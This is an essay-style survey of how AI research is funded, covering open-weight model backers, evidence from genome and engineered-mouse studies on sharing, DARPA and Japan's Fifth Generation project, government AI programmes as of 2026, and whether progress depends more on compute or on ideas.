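### Who pays for the strongest open models

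The strongest models that anyone can download now come mostly from companies, and most of them have open weights but are not open source. Lerner and Tirole draw a similar distinction between open-source programs and "shareware", which users can run without seeing its source code. People who download an open-weight model can examine its parameters and train it further. However, they cannot rebuild it or trace most of its faults to their causes without the original data and code, so Raymond's argument about many eyeballs applies only in part.

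| Model | Developer | Who paid | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | EleutherAI | Companies that lent compute | Weights, training code and data |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience | French taxpayers; employers of the contributors | Weights, training code and some of the data |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Weights and a detailed description |
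| Olmo 3 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Mainly charitable money | Weights, training code and data |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | Investors, including Alibaba | Weights |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon | Amazon's other businesses | Weights |

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek, so he did not need to persuade outside investors. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but it led many people to think that frontier research had become cheap.

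Ai2's Olmo is the main exception to company control. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 as a nonprofit in 2014 and gave it $125 million a few years later. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised a further $152 million for open models. Stanford HAI reports that one version of Olmo matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because Ai2 chose and cleaned its data carefully. Ai2 published its methods, so other developers can copy them. Similar scores on a few benchmarks don't prove that the two models were equally capable, but the result suggests that some of the money spent on larger models could have achieved more.

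Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity in October 2026. The gap must also be longer if we count the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released.

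The gap may be short partly because open developers learn from closed laboratories. They can see which approaches have worked, and can sometimes train on the answers that closed models give. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. If the closed laboratories slowed down, open developers might slow down too. But closed laboratories also learn from open ones, and DeepSeek published several methods that made training cheaper.

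The record of these models is much stronger evidence for open release than for volunteer labour. Moonshot and Amazon decide what to build and pay their own staff to build it. Outsiders then test and adapt the finished model.

### What happened when access became easier

It is hard to test whether sharing speeds up later AI research, because laboratories choose what to share. Two studies from biology come closer to an experiment.

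*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) examines the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, its laboratories had to post new data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and released a draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

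Celera's restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, until the public project sequenced them too. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. About 3% of them had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, so Celera's may have been less promising to begin with.

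Williams dealt with this in two ways. She followed the same genes over time and found that publications about a gene increased as soon as Celera's restrictions ended. She also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research gave no sign that it had chosen the more promising ones first. Scientists were soon publishing at the same rate on both groups, but they still knew less about the genes sequenced in 2003, which is consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research. Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

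*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined research on genetically engineered mice. DuPont held rights over some kinds and restricted their use. In the late 1990s, the National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made these mice easier for academics to obtain. The study compared research on them with research on other engineered mice, before and after the change. A general rise in interest in engineered mice should have appeared in both groups.

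After the agreements, researchers did more follow-on work with the affected mice. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study put the increase in citations at 20% to 40%. Much of the new work came from people who had not used the mice before and who explored a wider range of questions. This fits the model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, in which company ownership closes off side lines of research. Two of the three also worked on the mouse study. Murray and colleagues also found that easier access did not reduce the number of new engineered mice that scientists created. However, most of the scientists who make such mice work in universities and care more about publications than licence fees, so a company might have reacted differently.

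These studies are the best evidence in favour of sharing, but the size of the effect in AI is hard to estimate. It could be smaller, because an AI laboratory that cannot see a rival's training method may find another that works as well, whereas a researcher who needs a particular gene has no substitute for it. It could also be larger, because AI companies often tell outsiders nothing about their methods, while Celera let academics read its data.

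### The case for secrecy

Developers have become much more secretive. In 2020, according to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had code that developers kept private. By 2025, only four of the 95 notable models had open-source training code. Developers most often released models by letting customers use them through the developer's own computers, as they did with 45 of the 95. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had started to delay some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its position.

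Defenders of secrecy reply with Arrow's point that companies neglect research when others can copy the results. Aghion calls this the "appropriability view" in his lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory must spend $200 million to find a better training method, which would bring in an extra $30 million a month until competitors caught up. If the laboratory expected to stay ahead for seven months, it would expect to earn $210 million and might fund the research. If it expected a lead of only three months, it would expect to earn $90 million and would not fund it. Nobody would then have the method, including the competitors who had hoped to copy it.

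The genome race is partly an example of this. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered. Williams notes that many observers credited the competition, and that the hope of owning data may have drawn Celera in. Celera's restrictions lasted about one year for 1,047 genes and about two years for 635, or some 2,300 gene-years. If competition brought the whole genome forward by just one month, it added as many gene-years of access as the restrictions took away. The comparison is crude because some genes matter far more than others, but it shows how easily a faster start could outweigh the harm from secrecy.

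Companies can be rewarded without secrecy, however. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its gene data. That would be harder in AI, where a company's most valuable secrets may be hundreds of small improvements that no official could price. A company could also publish its methods after a delay, once it had secured most of the profit from them. Six months may be a reasonable delay for a paper, but many laboratories never publish the details.

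Investors have not yet behaved as the case for secrecy predicts. In early 2025, an Axios writer suggested that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture funds that had backed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but both went on to release much stronger models and greatly increase their revenue. In the summer of 2026, the same writer's *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* warned that Moonshot's cheap and powerful Kimi K3 threatened the returns investors expected from the two companies. Anthropic's stock market listing still succeeded that November, even though open-weight models were only months behind. OpenAI's difficulty raising money that autumn fits the warning better, though it had other possible causes.

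Some investor-funded companies gain from giving models away. In 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter supporting open weights, and Axios thought most of them probably expected open models to increase demand for what they sell. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, whoever made it. Open developers therefore have richer supporters than EleutherAI had, but those supporters may lose interest if free models stop helping their other businesses.

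## The case for government programmes

BigScience could train BLOOM only because French public bodies gave it time on a supercomputer. Defenders of government programmes want the state to go further by choosing a goal and paying for the whole effort. A government can raise more money than any donor, and it does not have to sell its stake within ten years. It can also give the results away, because taxpayers do not expect a financial return. The United States paid for much of the early AI research, and in the 1980s it and Japan each spent heavily on a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. Neither programme reached that goal, though the officials may not have been to blame.

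### DARPA's early grants

Private money paid for the first organised meeting on AI. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and IBM helped to organise it, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report from about 1960 opposed broad support for the field.

The American military took over most of the cost of AI research. Air Force money had already paid for the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. In 1962 the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for computing. Its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted computers to work as partners to people, and he saw AI as part of that.

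Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes how the office worked. A few programme managers, who often came from the groups the office funded, could start a project much faster than other agencies could. They gave most of their money to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and funded the strongest groups for three years at a time. Like venture capitalists, they expected most projects to fail and a few successes to make up for them, but they did not need to own those successes. Allen Newell, who helped write the Logic Theorist, recalled that his group told the agency its plans only "in sort of general terms".

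These informal methods had drawbacks. Licklider seems to have taken no outside advice when he reviewed MIT's largest proposal, which came from a former colleague. He later returned to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman found few accusations of favouritism, even from researchers outside the favoured groups, but a scientist with an unfashionable idea at another university had little chance of the same support.

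Speech recognition shows how long such research can take. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. One from Carnegie Mellon came close to the target of a 1,000-word vocabulary and may have beaten it. But researchers and officials disagreed about the tests, and DARPA cancelled the next five years of work. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method as students in the programme, took it to IBM and then to a subsidiary of Exxon, which soon left the business. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and DARPA gave them contracts from 1986. In 1997 Dragon launched a general dictation program for continuous speech, 26 years after the first grants.

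A ten-year venture fund could not have waited that long. But DARPA also stopped large-scale funding for about eight years, while companies including IBM continued the research.

DARPA had become less patient for political reasons. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. It repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept its stricter policies. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and a measure of success for every project. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's spending in the early 1970s to about 40%. So a government laboratory without investors may still depend on one official's opinion, much as DeepMind depended on Google's executives.

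In Communications of the ACM's *Special Issue* (2025) on federal funding, the computer scientist David Patterson estimates that five publicly funded projects from one career at one university led to product sales of about 10,000 times the government's spending and tax revenue of more than 1,000 times that spending. However, these projects were unusually successful, and companies also had to spend money to develop, make and sell the products. Some of the inventions might have appeared without the grants, so the figures do not show how much the grants sped up development.

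### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS), a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The four earlier generations of computer had differed mainly in their electronics.

The planners chose logic programming. A logic program lists facts and rules, such as "Mari is Ken's parent" and "a parent's parent is a grandparent", whereas an ordinary program lists instructions for the computer to carry out. The computer works out what follows from the facts and rules, and each step in this reasoning is called a logical inference. The planners hoped that a computer with many processors, all making inferences at the same time, would be powerful enough for AI.

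MITI set up a research centre called ICOT, and Japanese computer companies lent it staff for three years at a time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of American AI, gives a budget of $500 million and notes that MITI planned no commercial products.

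According to ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, researchers began with machines that made one inference at a time, moved on to parallel machines, and finally wrote software for them. The resulting computer could make 100 million logical inferences a second, according to the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, which ranked ICOT's work with the best in the world. ICOT also wrote new programming languages for the computer and tried it on problems such as legal reasoning, but nobody had a program that could use its speed to think like a person.

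The hardware did not sell either. Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming, wrote in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that Japanese companies refused to turn it into products. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) suggests a reason: ordinary computers may improve so much during the development of a specialised one that its advantage disappears. For example, if ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they become ten times faster in five years, so a special design that takes five years to build must start with more than a tenfold advantage to be worth building. Bibel still thought that special hardware might be worthwhile for logic.

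The project ended on schedule. From April 1993 ICOT spent two more years adapting its technology to ordinary computers.

In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren blamed some of the project's difficulties on its plan. He thought the fixed phases, milestones and promised machines had kept ICOT from changing direction and suited industrial development better than basic research. ICOT said it planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before. Both accounts could be right, because a centre can revise its next stage and still have to deliver a machine it promised years earlier. Warren also credited the project with a major scientific impact, above all on logic programming, his own field. That impact was international. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), ICOT switched to other languages when it combined logic programming with parallel computing, and centres outside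 Japan did the work on parallel versions of Prolog, the best-known logic language.

The Fifth Generation project may have had its largest effect on other governments' budgets. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher, praised it at its launch in Tokyo in 1981. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments to warn about it. He also co-wrote a book calling for a national response. Britain's Alvey programme received $500 million, the European ESPRIT programme $1.5 billion over five years, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative $1 billion over ten. Together they had at least six times Japan's budget, though they did not spend all of it on AI. Fear of a rival can speed up research even when the rival is doing badly.

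### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, in addition to its usual computing research. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office and had helped design the internet, pictured the programme as a pyramid in which progress in each layer would make the next one possible. Shared services such as chip-making were at the bottom, with better chips, parallel computers and AI software above them, and machine intelligence at the top.

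Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted that Congress would fund the research without specific products, so he insisted that the plan also promise a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Cooper thought that work on these products would drive the research forward, while Kahn expected the research to show which products were possible. According to Roland and Shiman, the published plan included both ideas without settling the disagreement.

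About 60% of the money went to industry, according to the National Research Council. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. Federal spending on AI, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share spent on applied work rose from 58% to 69%.

All three products relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Under a medical rule, for example, certain symptoms and a certain test result might mean that a patient probably has a particular infection. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes their figures for MYCIN, an early system that diagnosed infections: its 475 rules took 20 person-years to produce. Strategic Computing called for 30,000 rules and a computer that could apply 12,000 of them a second. At MYCIN's rate, writing that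 many rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years, so DARPA paid two companies to develop tools that would make the job much faster.

Computers did become fast enough, but the expert systems did not work at that scale. Knowledge useful for one task was hard to apply to another, and the rules worked poorly with pictures and sound. By 1987 DARPA was preparing to end both companies' contracts.

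The eight-ton driverless vehicle had trouble detecting the road because of tree shadows, patches of new asphalt and sunlight on polished pebbles. When engineers added a camera that could turn to follow bends, the vehicle swerved from side to side and drove off the road. Its builders also had to pass public demonstrations on fixed dates, so they wrote software for those tests rather than for driving in general. One company's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads and could not be tried in a car park.

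Other parts of the programme did well. A service called MOSIS combined chip designs from many researchers and students into one production run, so that each could have a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989. DARPA's money also helped to establish parallel computing, which uses many processors at once. Modern AI depends on it, though today's machines have a different design. A planning program called DART helped to organise military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report that it saved the Defense Department more than Strategic Computing had cost, so the programme may have paid for itself even though it missed its main goal.

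Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had written the plan, all left DARPA within months of each other in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted. Budget crises followed in 1986 and 1987. Later managers moved the money towards supercomputers for problems such as weather prediction, and Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993.

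### Did the state fail, or the technology?

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its managers never connected its parts. *ARPA and SCI* puts more weight on the limits of the technology. Better managers could not have made expert systems work with tens of thousands of rules, or given a 1985 computer enough power to recognise a road in all weathers.

The Japanese project supports the second explanation. ICOT kept to one plan for ten years, while DARPA changed its plan every year or two. If management had been the main problem, one of these opposite approaches might have come much closer to machine intelligence. Investor-funded companies that sold expert systems also did badly in the commercial crash of the late 1980s, although no official directed them.

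A different technology would probably not have saved either programme. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argued that MITI had no alternative to logic in 1982, because neural networks were "a good seven years away". That was too optimistic, since the chips and labelled pictures that made AlexNet possible were more than 20 years away. Treleaven also noticed that the plan for Japan's next programme, Real World Computing, was almost the same as the old one, with neural networks in place of logic. It ran through the 1990s and did not produce a system like AlexNet.

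State direction did make the mistake more expensive. In 1971 DARPA had paid several groups to try different approaches to speech, and the most successful commercial method came from statistics, outside mainstream AI. The National Research Council concludes that funders should support competing approaches. Kahn's pyramid made this harder because each layer depended on the others. If five layers each have an independent 70% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.7^5, or about 17%. DARPA had no substitute ready when expert systems failed, although the successful layers were still useful on their own.

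OpenAI also concentrated on one approach, but it could raise its spending in steps because it had a scaling curve. MITI and DARPA had no such curve for logic programs or expert systems. A government that waited for a scaling curve before spending heavily would lose less money, but by then investors might be willing to fund the work too.

### The investors who expected governments to pay

In 2018 six investors and other specialists in financing technology discussed general AI at a conference in Prague. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports that they agreed private money would not pay for it. Venture capitalists wanted their money back in five to ten years, and general AI seemed much further away. Marian Gazdik, who worked with start-ups in Europe, said, "Investors only fund something when they see the end of the tunnel". One speaker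 thought that even companies such as Google and IBM would find the wait too long.

The panel therefore wanted governments to pay until the goal was close enough for start-ups to take over. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein make a very similar argument for universities. Some panellists, themselves private managers, added that officials should have private managers invest the public money.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI less than a year later, and by the early 2020s private investors were paying for most frontier research. Language models brought in revenue while general AI was still distant, whereas the panel had assumed that investors would earn nothing until it was achieved. Google had also been paying DeepMind's losses since 2014, despite the uncertainty.

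The panel was partly right about the process. Gazdik also said investors behave like sheep and wait for somebody else to make "the first big move". Taxpayers and donors had paid for much of the early work, and venture funds invested heavily only after Microsoft put in a billion dollars. But no government had to build a general AI, or even a large language model, to persuade investors.

### Government programmes in 2026

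Most government programmes now have less money than the largest AI companies, and few try to compete with them. The table includes two proposals that no government has adopted.

| Programme | Money | Does it aim to build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | $35 million for an operations centre | No, it lends computers to researchers |
| Genesis Mission (United States) | $293 million in one call for proposals | No, it builds AI for science |
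| National venture guidance fund (China) | About 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over 20 years, for several technologies | Only through companies it invests in |
| AI gigafactories (European Union) | About €30 billion, much of it private | Not itself, but its users could |
| "CERN for AI" (proposal) | €30–35 billion over three years, in one version | Yes |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI (proposal) | None yet | Yes, through contracts with companies |

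The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. OpenAI's revenue that autumn was close to $70 billion a year, or about $35 million every four and a half hours. But a little computing power can make a large difference to a university. In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

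President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is to build AI for subjects such as physics, materials and energy, using its laboratories' data and supercomputers. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In March 2026 it invited proposals for $293 million of research, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer think that such speed can help research, but that it favours universities that already have teams and partners.

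The department also plans to build a computer called Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle, using 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, Solstice would draw about 0.2 gigawatts. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, more than nine times as much. But OpenAI has to use much of that capacity to serve customers, and Solstice would still be very large for a scientific computer.

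Chinese guidance funds are closer to venture capital. Officials put in some public money, invite local governments, banks and companies to add more, and buy shares in businesses that suit national plans. In March 2025 they announced a national fund that they hope will attract nearly 1 trillion yuan and last 20 years, about twice as long as a typical venture fund. The target averages $7 billion a year, shared among AI, quantum computing and other technologies, while OpenAI raised more than $100 billion in early 2026 alone. City funds have also bought shares in AI companies, including Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, so governments are among the investors behind China's advanced models.

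The European Union's gigafactories are large computing centres that companies and researchers will share. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. The Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips for each. At 2 kilowatts a chip, seven such centres would draw 1.4 gigawatts, or about three quarters of the power OpenAI alone had in 2025. A European company could train a frontier model there if it had enough of the chips to itself, but the Commission would then have to turn other users away.

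Some Europeans want a single, focused AI laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund jointly and that publishes its results. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The laboratory might let others build on its results sooner than a company would, though its members might refuse to publish a model they thought dangerous. It would also need to hire researchers whom companies can pay far more, which is less of a problem for CERN because no company builds particle colliders.

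The American proposal is more secretive and more military. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China, with multiyear government contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4% of America's national output at its peak, which would now be roughly $125 billion a year. Anthropic raised about $158 billion from investors in 2026, in its Series H and its stock market listing. A project on the wartime scale would therefore give the state about as much money a year as one leading company raised in 2026, although Congress could choose to spend more.

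A government could make rival laboratories share their computers and methods, which investors probably could not do. If four companies of equal size put all their compute into one training run, the model's loss would be about 7% lower than one company could achieve alone, according to the curve that OpenAI published in 2020. Shared methods might help more, since each laboratory has discoveries that the others lack. But the country would then have one research plan instead of four, and if that plan was wrong, as Japan's and DARPA's were, no American rival would be left to try something else.

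## Is progress limited by money or by ideas?

People who disagree about the fastest route to advanced AI often disagree about whether research is short of compute or ideas. If it is short of compute, the route with the most money should be fastest, and in recent years that has been investor funding. A shortage of ideas would make the freedom to try different things more important than budget size. Sutskever thought in 2016 that OpenAI was short of ideas, but by 2017 he was more worried about compute. Researchers have since tried to measure how much each contributes to progress, but the two are hard to separate.

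### How to measure an idea

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the compute needed to get the same result. Suppose a laboratory needs 800 GPUs for a month to train a model that predicts text with a certain accuracy. Two years later, a better method reaches the same accuracy in a month with 100 GPUs of the same type. The eightfold saving in compute comes entirely from the method.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues, mostly from Epoch AI, compared 231 language models of different dates and sizes. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be between five and 14 months. At eight months per halving, the compute needed falls eightfold in two years, as in the example. Hardware performance takes about two years to double. The transformer alone saved as much compute as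 almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Even so, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in language models to more compute and training data, and only 5–40% to better algorithms. Algorithms improved very fast, but compute grew faster.

The estimate that compute accounts for 60–95% of progress relies on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Suppose more compute alone would raise a model's score by 4 points, a better algorithm alone by 1 point, and both together by 7. Compute adds 4 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 5. The algorithm adds 1 or 3, so it gets 2. But 2 of the 7 points appear only when a laboratory has both, and the method splits them equally. If much of the real progress was like those 2 points, we can't use the 60–95% figure to work out how far research would have got with less money.

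### Ideas that pay off at scale

The earlier estimate implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They ran ablation experiments, in which they took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most single changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The total was still below 100 when they included other studies' estimates for inventions they had not tested.

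They then repeated some comparisons at several sizes. The most important was between the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design before it. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

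A gap like this widens when two methods improve at different rates. If the reducible part of the old method's loss is proportional to C^−a, and that of the new method to C^−b, with b larger than a, then the saving from the new method grows with the compute C:

saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

For example, if a is three quarters of b, the saving grows as C^0.25. A method that halves the cost of a small experiment would then cut the cost of an experiment 10,000 times larger by a factor of 20.

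Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 2023 budgets and estimated that, at that scale, the transformer had made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. At a very small scale, algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of better chips would bring. Rich laboratories therefore gained much more from the same published ideas than laboratories with small budgets did.

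This makes it harder to say what counts as an idea. A laboratory could adopt the transformer in 2017, have no further ideas, and spend more each year, and its methods would still seem to improve every year compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against the LSTM, but nothing when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues credited to algorithms may therefore have come from spending, though that spending would have achieved far less without the transformer.

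The exact multipliers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers, and similar effort might have made large LSTMs perform better. The study only roughly estimates the effect of better training data, and it leaves out the reinforcement learning that later taught models to reason. But the gap between LSTMs and transformers widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the basic finding does not rest on extrapolation alone.

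### Can a small laboratory find them?

A researcher with little compute may not notice the benefit of an idea that helps mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each word, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design in a training run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

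A typical academic researcher has four GPUs. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the smaller run would take about 17 hours and the larger one nearly 200 years. The researcher would see a 10% gain, which could easily be due to chance or slightly better settings. An idea that did worse in small tests but better in large ones would be even less likely to be discovered, because nobody would have a reason to pay for the large test.

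OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in the 2020 study that produced its scaling curve. It advised laboratories to put most of any extra compute into larger models, with relatively little extra text. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the study. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with billions of parameters, and found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.7 to this better balance. The correction required many expensive training runs rather than a brilliant new theory.

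The transformer was cheap to invent. Google's researchers trained the largest model in their 2017 paper in three and a half days on eight GPUs, which a well-equipped university could have afforded. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs also showed up in small experiments, although it was much larger in big ones.

Cheap experiments have continued to produce useful methods. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. One early record used a new training method called Muon, which Moonshot later adapted for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But the contest lists only changes that worked at 124 million parameters, so we cannot tell how many ideas entrants dropped that would have helped only larger models.

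The case for investor funding is therefore stronger when it rests on the cost of testing ideas than on the cost of having them. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a large laboratory has plenty of ideas it lacks the computing power to test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on its most capable models, the Astra class. In a week, the computing power used for training experiments on those models fell by 59%, but researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for similar experiments on other models. Some of those experiments may have been much less valuable, however.

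### Who had the ideas behind language models?

Companies developed most of the recent ideas in large language models, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023). The paper lists the innovations in the ten largest publicly documented language models up to June 2023 and traces each one to the paper that introduced it. The models used Google's innovations most often, even with DeepMind counted separately. OpenAI's were used about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's.

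The count compares companies only with each other, and it credits a company with a paper if any author worked there. Cottier and colleagues single out two Google innovations, one of which is layer normalisation, a method that keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Two of its three inventors were at the University of Toronto, and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both Toronto and Google. The count also leaves out older ideas that today's models still depend on. The table below adds some of these and a later idea from a university.

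| Idea | Year | Where its inventors worked |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | Technical University of Munich; IDSIA, a Swiss research institute |
| Attention, which lets a model weigh the words most relevant to the next step | 2014 | University of Montreal; Jacobs University Bremen |
| Adam, a method of adjusting parameters during training | 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto |
| Residual connections, shortcuts that make very deep networks trainable | 2015 | Microsoft |
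| Layer normalisation | 2016 | University of Toronto; Google |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google |
| Learning a task from examples in the instructions (GPT-3) | 2020 | OpenAI |
| Equal growth of model size and training text | 2022 | DeepMind |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run a transformer on GPUs | 2022 | Stanford University; University at Buffalo |

The transformer combined public and private research. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation program that read sentences one word at a time, much as an LSTM does. *Attention Is All You Need*, from a Google team also working on translation, kept the attention and removed the word-by-word reading, so a GPU could process a whole passage at once. The team also used residual connections, layer normalisation and Adam. The invention therefore depended on several years of published work, about half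 of it from universities, and on a company with a translation service to improve.

Google published the transformer, but by 2023 OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with an estimated three times as much compute as Google had used for PaLM 2, Google's largest publicly announced model at the time. For a few years, anyone could learn the most important idea in the field for free by reading the research papers. Most laboratories lacked either the money to use it at full scale or the willingness to bet so much on one approach.

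### The gap in compute

Universities once trained most of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers built 81% in 2022. That year, companies working alone released 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters, and universities working alone released one.

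The gap is smaller in everyday research. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with company members reported using hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did in 2021. A gap of that size slows research but would rarely make an idea impossible to test. At the frontier, the largest company model used more than 100 times as much compute as the largest model of its general type from an academically led team, which was trained on protein sequences using a government supercomputer.

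Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics' share of papers had fallen most in subjects where authors increasingly mentioned large-scale computing. This could partly reflect choice, because academics may prefer less crowded questions. They have also turned to studying models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and closely related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. FlashAttention came from two universities in 2022, so researchers outside the companies could still make important contributions. But training costs have risen a great deal since then, which has made it more expensive to check whether a new method works at full size.

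### Buying research from machines

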